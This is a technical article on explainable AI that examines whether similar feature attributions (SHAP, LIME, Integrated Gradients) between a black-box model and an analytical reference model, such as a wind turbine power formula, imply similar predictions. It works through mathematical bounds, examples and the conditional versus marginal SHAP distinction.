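# Does similarity of explanations between black-box and analytical models reflect similarity of predictions?

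## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Engineers can predict a wind turbine's power output with a physical formula or with a neural network trained on the turbine's operating records. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) gave both kinds of model the same three inputs (wind speed, air density and turbulence) and calculated how much each input contributed to each prediction. Wind speed contributed by far the most in both.

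Such a match naturally suggests that the network has learned the physics and that the two models will predict similar power figures. Whether their predictions are in fact similar is a question for explainable AI, the part of machine learning research that tries to describe how trained models reach their outputs. An engineer can check a formula but can't check a large network by reading it, so a network looks safer if its explanations resemble the formula's.

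### Models and their explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" for functions that are too complicated for people to understand or that their owners keep secret. Complexity matters most here. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are black-box models because no person can read off the rule that turns their inputs into outputs.

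An analytical model is a formula or short procedure from which a reader can derive the use of each input. The power that a turbine draws from the wind, for instance, is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,v^3\,c_p,$$

where $\rho$ is the air density, $A$ the area that the rotor sweeps, $v$ the wind speed and $c_p$ the share of the wind's power that the rotor extracts. With $c_p$ fixed, doubling the density doubles the power, while doubling the wind speed multiplies it by eight. Linear models, short rule lists and small decision trees belong here too; Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable forms. An analytical model that serves as the yardstick for a black box is its reference model.

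The explanations compared are mostly feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with $d$ features, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

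$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ appears, and average that movement over all possible orders. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

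SHAP values have a property called local accuracy: they add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which is normally the model's average prediction,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - \phi_0.$$

If a turbine model predicts 800 kilowatts on average and 1,100 for one hour, local accuracy means that the attributions for that hour add up to 300. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the uniqueness result with full proofs.

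The uniqueness holds only once the analyst has decided how to treat features whose values are unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two common choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The analyst can fill in the unknown features from reference data regardless of the known ones, or average over the values that are likely given the known ones. The results agree when the features are independent and generally differ when they are correlated.

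**LIME.** The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model $h$ to the black box in the neighbourhood of one input:

$$\min_{h}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-h(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(h), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

LIME makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the black box on each. Each copy's weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as its distance $D$ from the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast. The simple model takes as input $z'$, a list of which parts are present in the copy, and $\Omega$ penalises the model's complexity. The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. The fit does not force them to add up to the black box's prediction, so LIME does not generally have local accuracy.

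**Gradients.** The simplest gradient explanation is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. A variant multiplies the slope by $x_i$. Both can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$: between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output rises by about 0.993, yet the slope at $x=1$ is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$:

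$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These values add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Attribution methods can give different numbers even for a transparent model. Suppose $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$, the input is $(1,4)$, and the two features are independent with a mean of 1 each. The SHAP value for a linear model is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which gives $(0,3)$. The gradient is $(3,1)$, and gradient times input is $(3,4)$. All three are correct, but the gradient ranks $x_1$ higher while the other two rank $x_2$ higher. The choice of baseline can also change the attributions. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally from a baseline of $(0,0)$ but gives all of it to $x_2$ from a baseline of $(1,0)$. They conclude that a disagreement between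 two attribution methods is informative about a model only when the methods share these choices. Similarly, when one method is used to compare two models, a difference in attributions may come from the settings unless the analyst holds the baseline and the reference data fixed.

### How to measure similarity

For predictions, let $g$ be the reference model. The mean squared difference over $n$ inputs is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (f(x_j)-g(x_j))^2$, in squared units of the output. Dividing by the variance of the black box's own predictions gives a figure without units,

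$$R^2(f,g) = 1-\frac{\sum_j (f(x_j)-g(x_j))^2}{\sum_j (f(x_j)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average prediction. A value of 1 means identical predictions. Some authors write $R^2$ for a squared correlation instead, and the two can be far apart: if $g$ is always twice $f$ and $f$ averages zero, the correlation is perfect and the $R^2$ above is 0. Conventions vary in direction as well. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the name "fidelity" for an average loss, so that lower is better.

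For classifiers, the usual measure is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label. This share can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. Two models that each flag 5 per cent of cases, with no case in common, still agree on 90 per cent of all cases. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, records one remedy for unbalanced data, computing agreement separately for each class.

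Explanations are compared as vectors, so they require other measures. In the table, $\phi$ is the black box's attribution and $\psi$ is the reference model's.

| Measure | Calculation | Does it change if one explanation is multiplied by a positive number? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\psi_i)^2}$ | Yes |
| L1 distance | $\sum_i\lvert\phi_i-\psi_i\rvert$ | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | $\sum_i\phi_i\psi_i \,/\, (\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert)$ | No |
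| Spearman rank correlation | $1-6\sum_i(R_i-Q_i)^2/(d(d^2-1))$, with $R_i$, $Q_i$ the ranks of feature $i$ (no ties) | No |
| Top-k overlap | Features among the $k$ largest in both, divided by $k$ | No |
| Sign agreement | Share of features with the same sign in both | No |

The last column matters for the question of predictions because some measures can show perfect agreement between explanations even when the predictions differ. Suppose that for one hour the reference model's SHAP values for wind speed, density and turbulence are 200, −20 and 10 kilowatts, and the network's are 400, −40 and 20. Cosine similarity and rank correlation are both 1, and the top features and all the signs match. But by local accuracy, the reference model's prediction is 190 kilowatts above its average and the network's is 380 above its own. Only the distances show a difference between the explanations, about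 201 kilowatts (Euclidean) and 230 kilowatts (L1).

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that two explanations can be a small Euclidean distance apart and still have different sets of top features. For example, the attributions $(5, 0.10, 0.09)$ and $(5, 0.09, 0.10)$ are only 0.014 apart, but they share only one of their top two features. Rank correlation can also miss a difference in sign. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute size, which is common, so an explanation and its exact negative correlate perfectly.

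Many comparisons leave out scale because analysts do not consider attribution values from different methods directly comparable. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 of the 25 data scientists interviewed held this view. LIME produces regression coefficients and SHAP produces shares of a prediction, so the interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs. This is a good reason to leave out scale when the methods differ, but it largely disappears when an analyst applies SHAP to two models of the same quantity, since all the attributions are then in the same unit, such as kilowatts.

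Letzgus and Müller correlated each feature's attributions across the dataset and combined the results in a weighted sum. They chose correlation because it does not penalise absolute differences between outputs, so two models can score highly in their study and still give different power figures. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine distance, which compares the direction of attributions but not their size. It is safer to add a measure that is sensitive to size. *XU-RS* (2026) does this when it checks whether repeated attribution calculations agree. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and a Euclidean distance of at most 10 per cent of the second vector's length, and presents these thresholds as working choices with no general guarantee.

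### Four conclusions that agreement might support

Suppose that a network's attributions do match the physical model's closely, in scale as well as pattern. An engineer might conclude any of the following:

1. The two models predict alike on the data at hand.
2. The network is accurate on that data.
3. The network will stay accurate on new kinds of data, such as a stormier winter than any in the records.
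4. The attributions are faithful, meaning that they describe what the network actually does to reach its predictions.

Agreement with a reference model differs from accuracy whenever the reference model is wrong. Guidotti and colleagues define accuracy as how well a model's predictions match the true outcomes, and fidelity as how well an interpretable model's predictions match those of the black box. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, called a surrogate, to the network's predictions. The surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the actual costs, lower than both the network (0.87) and an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs (0.78).

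Fidelity can stay nearly the same on new kinds of data while the surrogate goes from less accurate than the network to more accurate. Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with an $R^2$ near 0.65 in both. But its error was clearly larger than the network's in the middle range and smaller in the richest tenth.

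Accuracy on familiar data is not a safer guide either. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. Its LIME explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed a weakness that could not be seen from the accuracy figure, which is the best argument for looking at explanations.

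An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its predictions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In comparisons with physics, an attribution that resembles a textbook formula will convince an engineer whether or not the network computes anything like that formula.

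Fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the score with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. The formula is secret, so her argument does not establish what COMPAS computes, but it shows why a close match to the scores is not enough to tell whether COMPAS depends on race.

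Usage of the word "faithful" varies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate "faithful" if its predictions equal the black box's at every input in the domain of interest. This is a much stronger requirement than agreement on a finite sample, but it still concerns only outputs. Local accuracy is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because any attributions with the right total satisfy it. For example, an explanation could credit all 300 kilowatts of a windy hour to air density and still be locally accurate.

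### Three kinds of reference model

How much agreement can show also depends on where the reference model comes from. In some experiments, it is the formula that generated the data. Researchers choose an equation, compute outcomes from it, often add noise, and train a black box on the result. They can then derive each feature's correct contribution under the equation, called the ground-truth attribution, but they cannot be sure that the black box learned the equation. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) explains that when an attribution departs from the formula, either the explanation method or the model may be at fault. In one synthetic dataset he discusses, the generating rule treats a feature as irrelevant for a cluster of points, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary uses that feature, so a faithful explanation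 of the network would count as an error. He prefers tests that explain a transparent model directly, because then only the explanation method can be at fault.

An independent domain model, such as the turbine formula, is not derived from the black box's training data, so agreement between the two is harder to attribute to a quirk of the dataset. But a domain model has errors of its own. Letzgus and Müller note that any departure from their physical model lowers a network's score, even one that corrects a known weakness in that model. They therefore treat poor agreement as a warning and do not try to maximise agreement.

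The remaining possibility is an interpretable model fitted by the analyst. If the analyst fits it to the same outcomes as the black box, both models can learn the same flaw. For example, a linear classifier trained on those newsgroup messages could also rely on "Posting". If the analyst fits it to the black box's predictions, it is a surrogate, and the fitting procedure maximises the similarity between its predictions and the black box's. A high $R^2$ then measures how well a simple model can imitate the black box and provides no independent check on either model.

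### Two directions

One can argue that two models' outputs should match because their attributions match, or that their attributions should match because their outputs do. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness relies on an assumption that includes both inferences, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of the assumption for later debate.

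Rudin's argument about race already gives a reason to doubt that models with similar predictions have similar explanations. Rashomon sets give another. These are groups of models that are almost equally accurate on a task but can have different explanations, though models can be equally accurate without making the same predictions. It also matters which inputs the predictions match on. To calculate SHAP values, a program may combine one hour's wind speed with another hour's air density, and LIME also runs the model on altered inputs. Two turbine models can agree on every recorded hour but differ on these artificial inputs, so their attributions can differ too.

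## What the mathematics guarantees in each direction

Three linear models are enough to show both inferences going wrong. Suppose that a turbine has two anemometers (wind gauges) whose readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.99. An analyst standardises the readings, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and compares two learned models, $f$ and $h$, with a reference model $g$:

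$$g(x)=x_1,\qquad f(x)=2x_1,\qquad h(x)=x_2.$$

The earlier formula for linear models gives SHAP values of $(x_1,0)$ for $g$, $(2x_1,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,x_2)$ for $h$. The cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value, between the attributions of $f$ and $g$, and 0 between those of $g$ and $h$.

Predictions rank the two learned models the other way round. If two linear models have weights $w$ and $u$, their predictions differ by $(w-u)^\top x$. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives

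$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[((w-u)^\top x)^2\bigr]=(w-u)^\top\Sigma\,(w-u),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The weights of $f$ and $g$ differ by $(1,0)$, so their mean squared difference is 1. The weights of $g$ and $h$ differ by $(1,-1)$, which gives $1-0.99-0.99+1=0.02$. As an $R^2$, the reference model matches $h$ at 0.98 and $f$ at only 0.75.

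An engineer choosing by cosine similarity would pick $f$, even though $h$'s predictions are much closer to the reference's on the recorded data. Explanations and predictions do constrain each other, but only under conditions that this example violates.

### From explanations to predictions

Local accuracy gives the main guarantee. Write $\phi_0$ and $\psi_0$ for the baselines of $f$ and $g$, that is, their average predictions. Then $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$ and $g(x)=\psi_0+\sum_i\psi_i$. Subtracting one from the other and taking absolute values term by term gives

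$$|f(x)-g(x)|\ \le\ |\phi_0-\psi_0|+\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i-\psi_i|.$$

The sum on the right is the L1 distance between the explanations, which was 230 kilowatts in the earlier turbine example. If the two models have the same average, their predictions for that hour can differ by at most that much, and they differ by 190. An analyst who has only the Euclidean distance can multiply it by $\sqrt d$ and use the result as the bound instead.

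A network that always predicts 50 kilowatts too much has the same SHAP values as a correct one, because the surplus goes into the baseline, which is the average prediction. Inferring similar predictions from similar attributions therefore also requires comparing the baselines.

The converse of the bound fails because differences between attributions can cancel. At the input $(1,1)$, the attributions of $g$ and $h$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The bound allows the predictions to differ by up to 2, but both models predict 1. A large distance between explanations is therefore poor evidence that the predictions differ.

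The same argument covers Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The paper calls the method's form of local accuracy "completeness". For this method, the baselines in the bound are the two models' predictions at the baseline input $x'$. The paper recommends choosing an $x'$ where the prediction is near zero. If this holds for both models, the baseline term is also near zero.

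LIME lacks local accuracy, so a bound on the gap between two black boxes must also include the errors of both local fits. Lundberg and Lee found one exception. LIME's regression returns the SHAP values when it uses particular weights and no complexity penalty. Those weights are infinite for the copy with every feature present and the copy with none, so the local model must match the black box exactly on both.

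Cosine similarity, rank correlation, top-k overlap and sign agreement ignore scale, so a high score on them does not guarantee similar predictions. SHAP values are linear in the model, so if $g$ has attributions $\psi$, then $c\,g$ has attributions $c\,\psi$ for any positive number $c$. The factor $c$ does not affect any of the four measures, but the gap between the two models' predictions grows without limit as $c$ grows. The model $f=2x_1$ is the case $g=x_1$, $c=2$.

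Rank-based measures also discard how much more important one feature is than another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and treats the weights as the correct explanation. It looks at six common agreement scores, all based on top features, ranks or signs. If the weights change to 0.5 and 0.3, every explanation keeps the same six scores. The same is true for any positive weights where the first is larger, such as 70 and 0.3. Rawal and colleagues object that such scores hide differences between models. A more basic problem for inferring predictions from explanations is that models with very different outputs can receive identical scores.

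Cosine similarity is easier to repair, because the distance follows from the cosine and the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\lVert\phi-\psi\rVert^2=\lVert\phi\rVert^2+\lVert\psi\rVert^2-2\,\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\psi\rVert\cos(\phi,\psi).$$

A study that reports both lengths along with the cosine has given its readers the bound back.

Two networks' attributions can also correlate partly because they are computed from the same data. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) took a network trained to predict wine quality, replaced its learned parameters with random ones in stages, and correlated the new attributions with the original ones at each stage. The correlation fell faster for methods that remove features, such as SHAP, than for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. A likely reason is that the last two methods multiply a slope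 by the input or by its distance from a baseline, and that factor stays the same when the network changes.

If two models $f$ and $g$ have equal gradients throughout a connected region (one in which a path inside the region joins any two points), their predictions there differ by a constant, because the gradient of $f-g$ is zero everywhere in the region. If the gradients instead differ by a vector of length at most $\delta$, then $f-g$ changes by at most $\delta$ times the length of any path in the region. If the predictions also match at one input, their difference at any other input is at most $\delta$ times the length of a path between the two inputs.

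Connectedness restricts when the guarantee applies. If a turbine's records cover light winds and storms but nothing in between, two models can have equal slopes in both ranges and agree in light winds, yet differ by 500 kilowatts in storms. The slopes must also match along whole paths. Where a feature's effect has levelled off, a model's slope is 0, the same as that of a model that always predicts 0, however far apart their predictions are.

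**Inputs the analyst has not checked.** All these bounds apply only to inputs at which the analyst has compared explanations. If the models are complicated enough, the analyst can infer nothing about the next hour from a match at one windy hour. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly proves that gradients are not informative about a model if one can assume only that it is differentiable. It also conjectures, more broadly, that a model has useful local explanations at every data point only if it is already simple.

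More can be inferred if the explanations are stable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations come with information about their robustness, and notes that they tend to be informative where one can find a region in which they vary little. By local accuracy, if each of three SHAP values stays within 5 kilowatts of its value at $x$ throughout a region, the prediction stays within 15 kilowatts of its value at $x$. If this is true of both models, the gap between their predictions anywhere in the region is at most 30 kilowatts larger than at $x$.

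Without stability, one needs to assume something about the model's form, such as additivity. A partial-dependence curve shows the average prediction as one feature varies. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that the sum of these curves is the best additive summary of a model when its features are independent.

### From predictions to explanations

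Suppose that the predictions of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input on which the explanation method runs them. SHAP averages predictions over such inputs to get $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. An average of differences no larger than $\varepsilon$ is itself no larger than $\varepsilon$, so $v_f(S)$ and $v_g(S)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $S$. The contribution of feature $i$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, and it involves two of these quantities, so it differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the models. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such contributions with weights that sum to 1. Hence

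$$|\phi_i-\psi_i|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every feature } i.$$

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove this bound for models with any number of outputs, provided that the analyst uses the same input and background distribution for both models. The bound applies to exact SHAP values. Programs usually approximate these values for large networks, which adds error.

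If two turbine models never differ by more than 10 kilowatts on the inputs queried, their SHAP values for each feature differ by at most twice that, or 20 kilowatts. Two models can come close to this limit. Suppose one predicts 10 kilowatts more than the other at one rare wind speed and 10 kilowatts less at all others. The average difference is then close to −10 kilowatts, so at the rare speed the SHAP values for wind speed differ by nearly 20 kilowatts.

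The bound limits how far an attribution can differ between the two models, but its sign and rank can still change. An attribution is guaranteed to have the same sign in both models if its size is more than $2\varepsilon$. Two attributions are guaranteed to keep their order if they are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the gap between them is also a weighted average of differences between two values of $v$. With $\varepsilon=10$ kilowatts, a turbulence attribution of 10 kilowatts in one model could be negative in the other. Two models can therefore make almost identical predictions and still have a low rank correlation between their attributions when many features have small effects.

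For classifiers, $\varepsilon$ is measured on the score that the method explains, usually a probability. Agreement on labels is much weaker than agreement on scores. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label, but $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.48.

Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for a family of methods that remove features. For SHAP and several others, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference in predictions. They warn that their bounds describe the worst case and were often far too loose in their experiments.

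**Gradients have no such bound.** Let

$$f(x)=g(x)+\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2).$$

The predictions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, but the slopes differ by $\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)$, which reaches $1/\varepsilon$. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ therefore brings the predictions closer together while increasing the largest difference between the slopes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the predictions agree to within 0.01 everywhere and the slopes differ by as much as 100.

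Integrated Gradients has the same weakness as soon as there are two features. Suppose the difference between the models is $\varepsilon\sin((x_1-x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$. The models agree exactly along the straight line between these points, because $x_1=x_2$ there. But along that line the difference has slope $1/\varepsilon$ with respect to $x_1$ and $-1/\varepsilon$ with respect to $x_2$, so the models' attributions for the two features differ by these same amounts. Completeness constrains only the sum of these two differences, which is 0.

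Both examples depend on a very fast ripple. If the slope of $f-g$ can't change quickly, close predictions do guarantee close slopes. In one dimension, let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the second derivative of $f-g$. Comparing $f-g$ at $x-t$ and $x+t$ shows that its slope at $x$ is at most $\varepsilon/t+Mt/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$. This bound shrinks with $\varepsilon$ as long as $M$ stays fixed. The result is hard to apply to large networks because $M$ is rarely known for them.

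Smoothness doesn't guarantee similar gradients if the predictions match only on the data. The models $g$ and $h$ are as smooth as possible, yet their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The readings vary almost entirely along the direction $(1,1)$, in which both gauges rise together, so the data contain little information about what happens when one gauge moves alone. Lin and colleagues note that gradient explanations are more robust to changes in the model if the analyst keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. Here that part is $(0.5,0.5)$ for both models.

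### Conditional and marginal SHAP values

For SHAP, whether similar predictions on the data guarantee similar explanations depends on how the analyst treats unknown features. The two options are now called **marginal** SHAP values, which fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and **conditional** SHAP values, which take the known ones into account (*shapr*, 2025). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and offered marginal ones as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree ensembles, calculate marginal values by default.

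The attributions given so far for the three models are marginal, so they also depend on inputs that combine the two gauges' readings from different hours. The two readings are independent on these recombined inputs, so the mean squared difference between $g$ and $h$ is 2, a hundred times as large as on the recorded data. The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds, but $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough to cover these much larger differences.

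Conditional values avoid such combinations. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution, the expected reading of one gauge, given the other, is 0.99 times the other's reading. The expected output of $g$ given only $x_2$ is therefore $0.99x_2$. Averaging over the two possible orders gives conditional SHAP values of $(x_1-0.495x_2,\ 0.495x_2)$ for $g$ and $(0.495x_1,\ x_2-0.495x_1)$ for $h$. At the input $(1,1)$, the values are $(0.505,0.495)$ for $g$ and $(0.495,0.505)$ for $h$, which are almost the same.

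| | $f$ and $g$ | $g$ and $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference in predictions | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cosine of marginal attributions | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine of conditional attributions at $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0.9998 |
| Mean squared distance, marginal attributions | 1 | 2 |
| Mean squared distance, conditional attributions | 0.51 | 0.010 |

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this in general. For conditional SHAP values, the mean squared distance between two models' explanations is never more than the mean squared difference between their predictions, with both averages taken over the data. Models whose predictions are close on average therefore have explanations that are close on average, even if their predictions differ a lot on a few inputs.

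The reason is fairly simple. Reveal the features in some order and track the expected value of $f-g$. Each step depends only on new information, so the steps are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of $f-g$. A SHAP difference is the average of one feature's steps over all orders, and averaging can't increase the mean square. Local accuracy supplies a limit on the other side, because the square of a sum of $d$ numbers is at most $d$ times the sum of their squares. Together,

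$$\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{Var}(f-g)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\psi_i)^2\ \le\ \operatorname{Var}(f-g).$$

Apart from a constant offset between the models, similarity of conditional SHAP values is therefore equivalent to similarity of predictions, up to a factor of $d$. Both columns of the table fit this, since 0.51 lies between 0.5 and 1, and 0.010 lies between 0.01 and 0.02. No other pairing of explanation and measure considered here is tied as closely to predictions. The connection depends on using a distance, because the conditional attributions of $f$ are still exactly twice those of $g$, so their cosine is still 1.

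Marginal SHAP values have only the lower limit. If the correlation between the gauges is $\rho$, the mean squared difference between the predictions of $g$ and $h$ is $2(1-\rho)$, while the mean squared distance between their marginal attributions is always 2. The ratio of the second to the first is $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 100 at a correlation of 0.99, 1,000 at 0.999, and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this can happen in general when features are dependent enough.

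They also show that marginal values can differ when the predictions on the data are identical. Suppose the two gauges never disagree by much, and a model matches the reference except that it adds 1,000 kilowatts whenever the first gauge reads high and the second reads low. That combination never occurs, so the models agree in every possible hour. Each gauge has its own threshold: the first reads high in a fifth of all hours, and the second reads low in a fifth. In an hour when both read high, learning only the first reading raises the expected difference between the models to $0.2\times1{,}000=200$ kilowatts, and then learning the second reduces it to zero. Averaged over the two orders, the models' attributions differ by 100 kilowatts for the first gauge and −100 for the second. Earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues established that people can deliberately build models that match on the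 data while their explanations differ more or less at will.

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover Financial Services, had a partly practical concern. US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, but a retrained model might make nearly the same predictions as the old one and have quite different marginal explanations.

An analyst who wants to infer similar marginal SHAP values from similar predictions should therefore compare the predictions on recombined inputs too. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal explanations are stable if the average difference is small over a mixture of real and recombined inputs. Lin and colleagues give a version for models that match only in some region. If the predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ there, a share $q$ of the queried inputs falls inside it, and all predictions lie between $-B$ and $B$,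 then each expected output $v(S)$ differs by at most

$$\varepsilon q+2B(1-q).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $B=1$ and 90% of queries inside the region, this comes to 0.209, nearly all of it from the 10% of queries outside. Each SHAP value can differ by up to twice this total.

The sensitivity of marginal SHAP values to recombined inputs helps when inferring similar predictions from similar explanations. Suppose that $f-g$ is a sum of functions of one feature each. The difference between the two models' marginal SHAP values for feature $i$ is then that feature's function minus its average. If the attributions match across the data, each function is close to constant, so the predictions also match on combinations of readings that have never occurred together. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove an inequality to this effect. It doesn't cover readings outside the range of the records, and because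 it requires the additive form, it doesn't apply if $f-g$ contains an unexpected interaction between features.

Conditional SHAP values are harder to calculate than marginal ones, because the program has to estimate how every group of features depends on every other. They can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains. In the example, $g$ doesn't use the second gauge, yet at $(1,1)$ that gauge receives 0.495 of the prediction. Its marginal value is 0, which is correct if the goal is to explain what the model computes.

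The choice between conditional and marginal values therefore depends on which conclusion the analyst wants to draw. Matching conditional values are good evidence that two models predict alike on the data, but poor evidence that they use the same inputs. If the second gauge ices up and sticks at its average reading, $h$ predicts average power in any wind, while $g$'s predictions are unaffected. This risk is visible in the marginal explanations but almost completely hidden in the conditional ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* similarly argues that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better for every purpose.

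### Same predictions and same reasoning

When $\varepsilon=0$, the bound on SHAP values becomes a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. An attribution method has this property if it gives identical attributions for any two networks whose predictions match on all inputs. They regard this as a requirement for any attribution method. A large network can often represent the same function with several sets of parameters, and which set it ends up with may depend on its random starting point. They see no reason for the attributions to depend on the starting point too.

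Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function. Lin and colleagues show that SHAP and all other methods based on removing features meet it too. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not meet it. They pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, using differences between two points instead of slopes. The chain rule for combining slopes across layers fails for such differences, so the result can depend on how the network divides up the calculation. With these methods, two networks can therefore have different explanations even if they make the same prediction for every input.

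Equality on all inputs is a strong condition, and Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing weak from strong invariance. Weak invariance guarantees equal attributions only if two models make equal predictions on all inputs, while strong invariance requires equal predictions only on realistic inputs. Conditional SHAP values have strong invariance, but marginal SHAP values have only weak invariance, as we saw in the example of the 1,000 kilowatts that never occur.

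Invariance also limits what attributions can show about faithfulness. One program might calculate $(x_1+x_2)^2$ by adding and then squaring, and another might calculate $x_1^2+2x_1x_2+x_2^2$ term by term. Both compute the same function, so every implementation-invariant method gives them identical attributions. A perfect match between a network's attributions and a formula's therefore can't show that the network follows the formula's steps.

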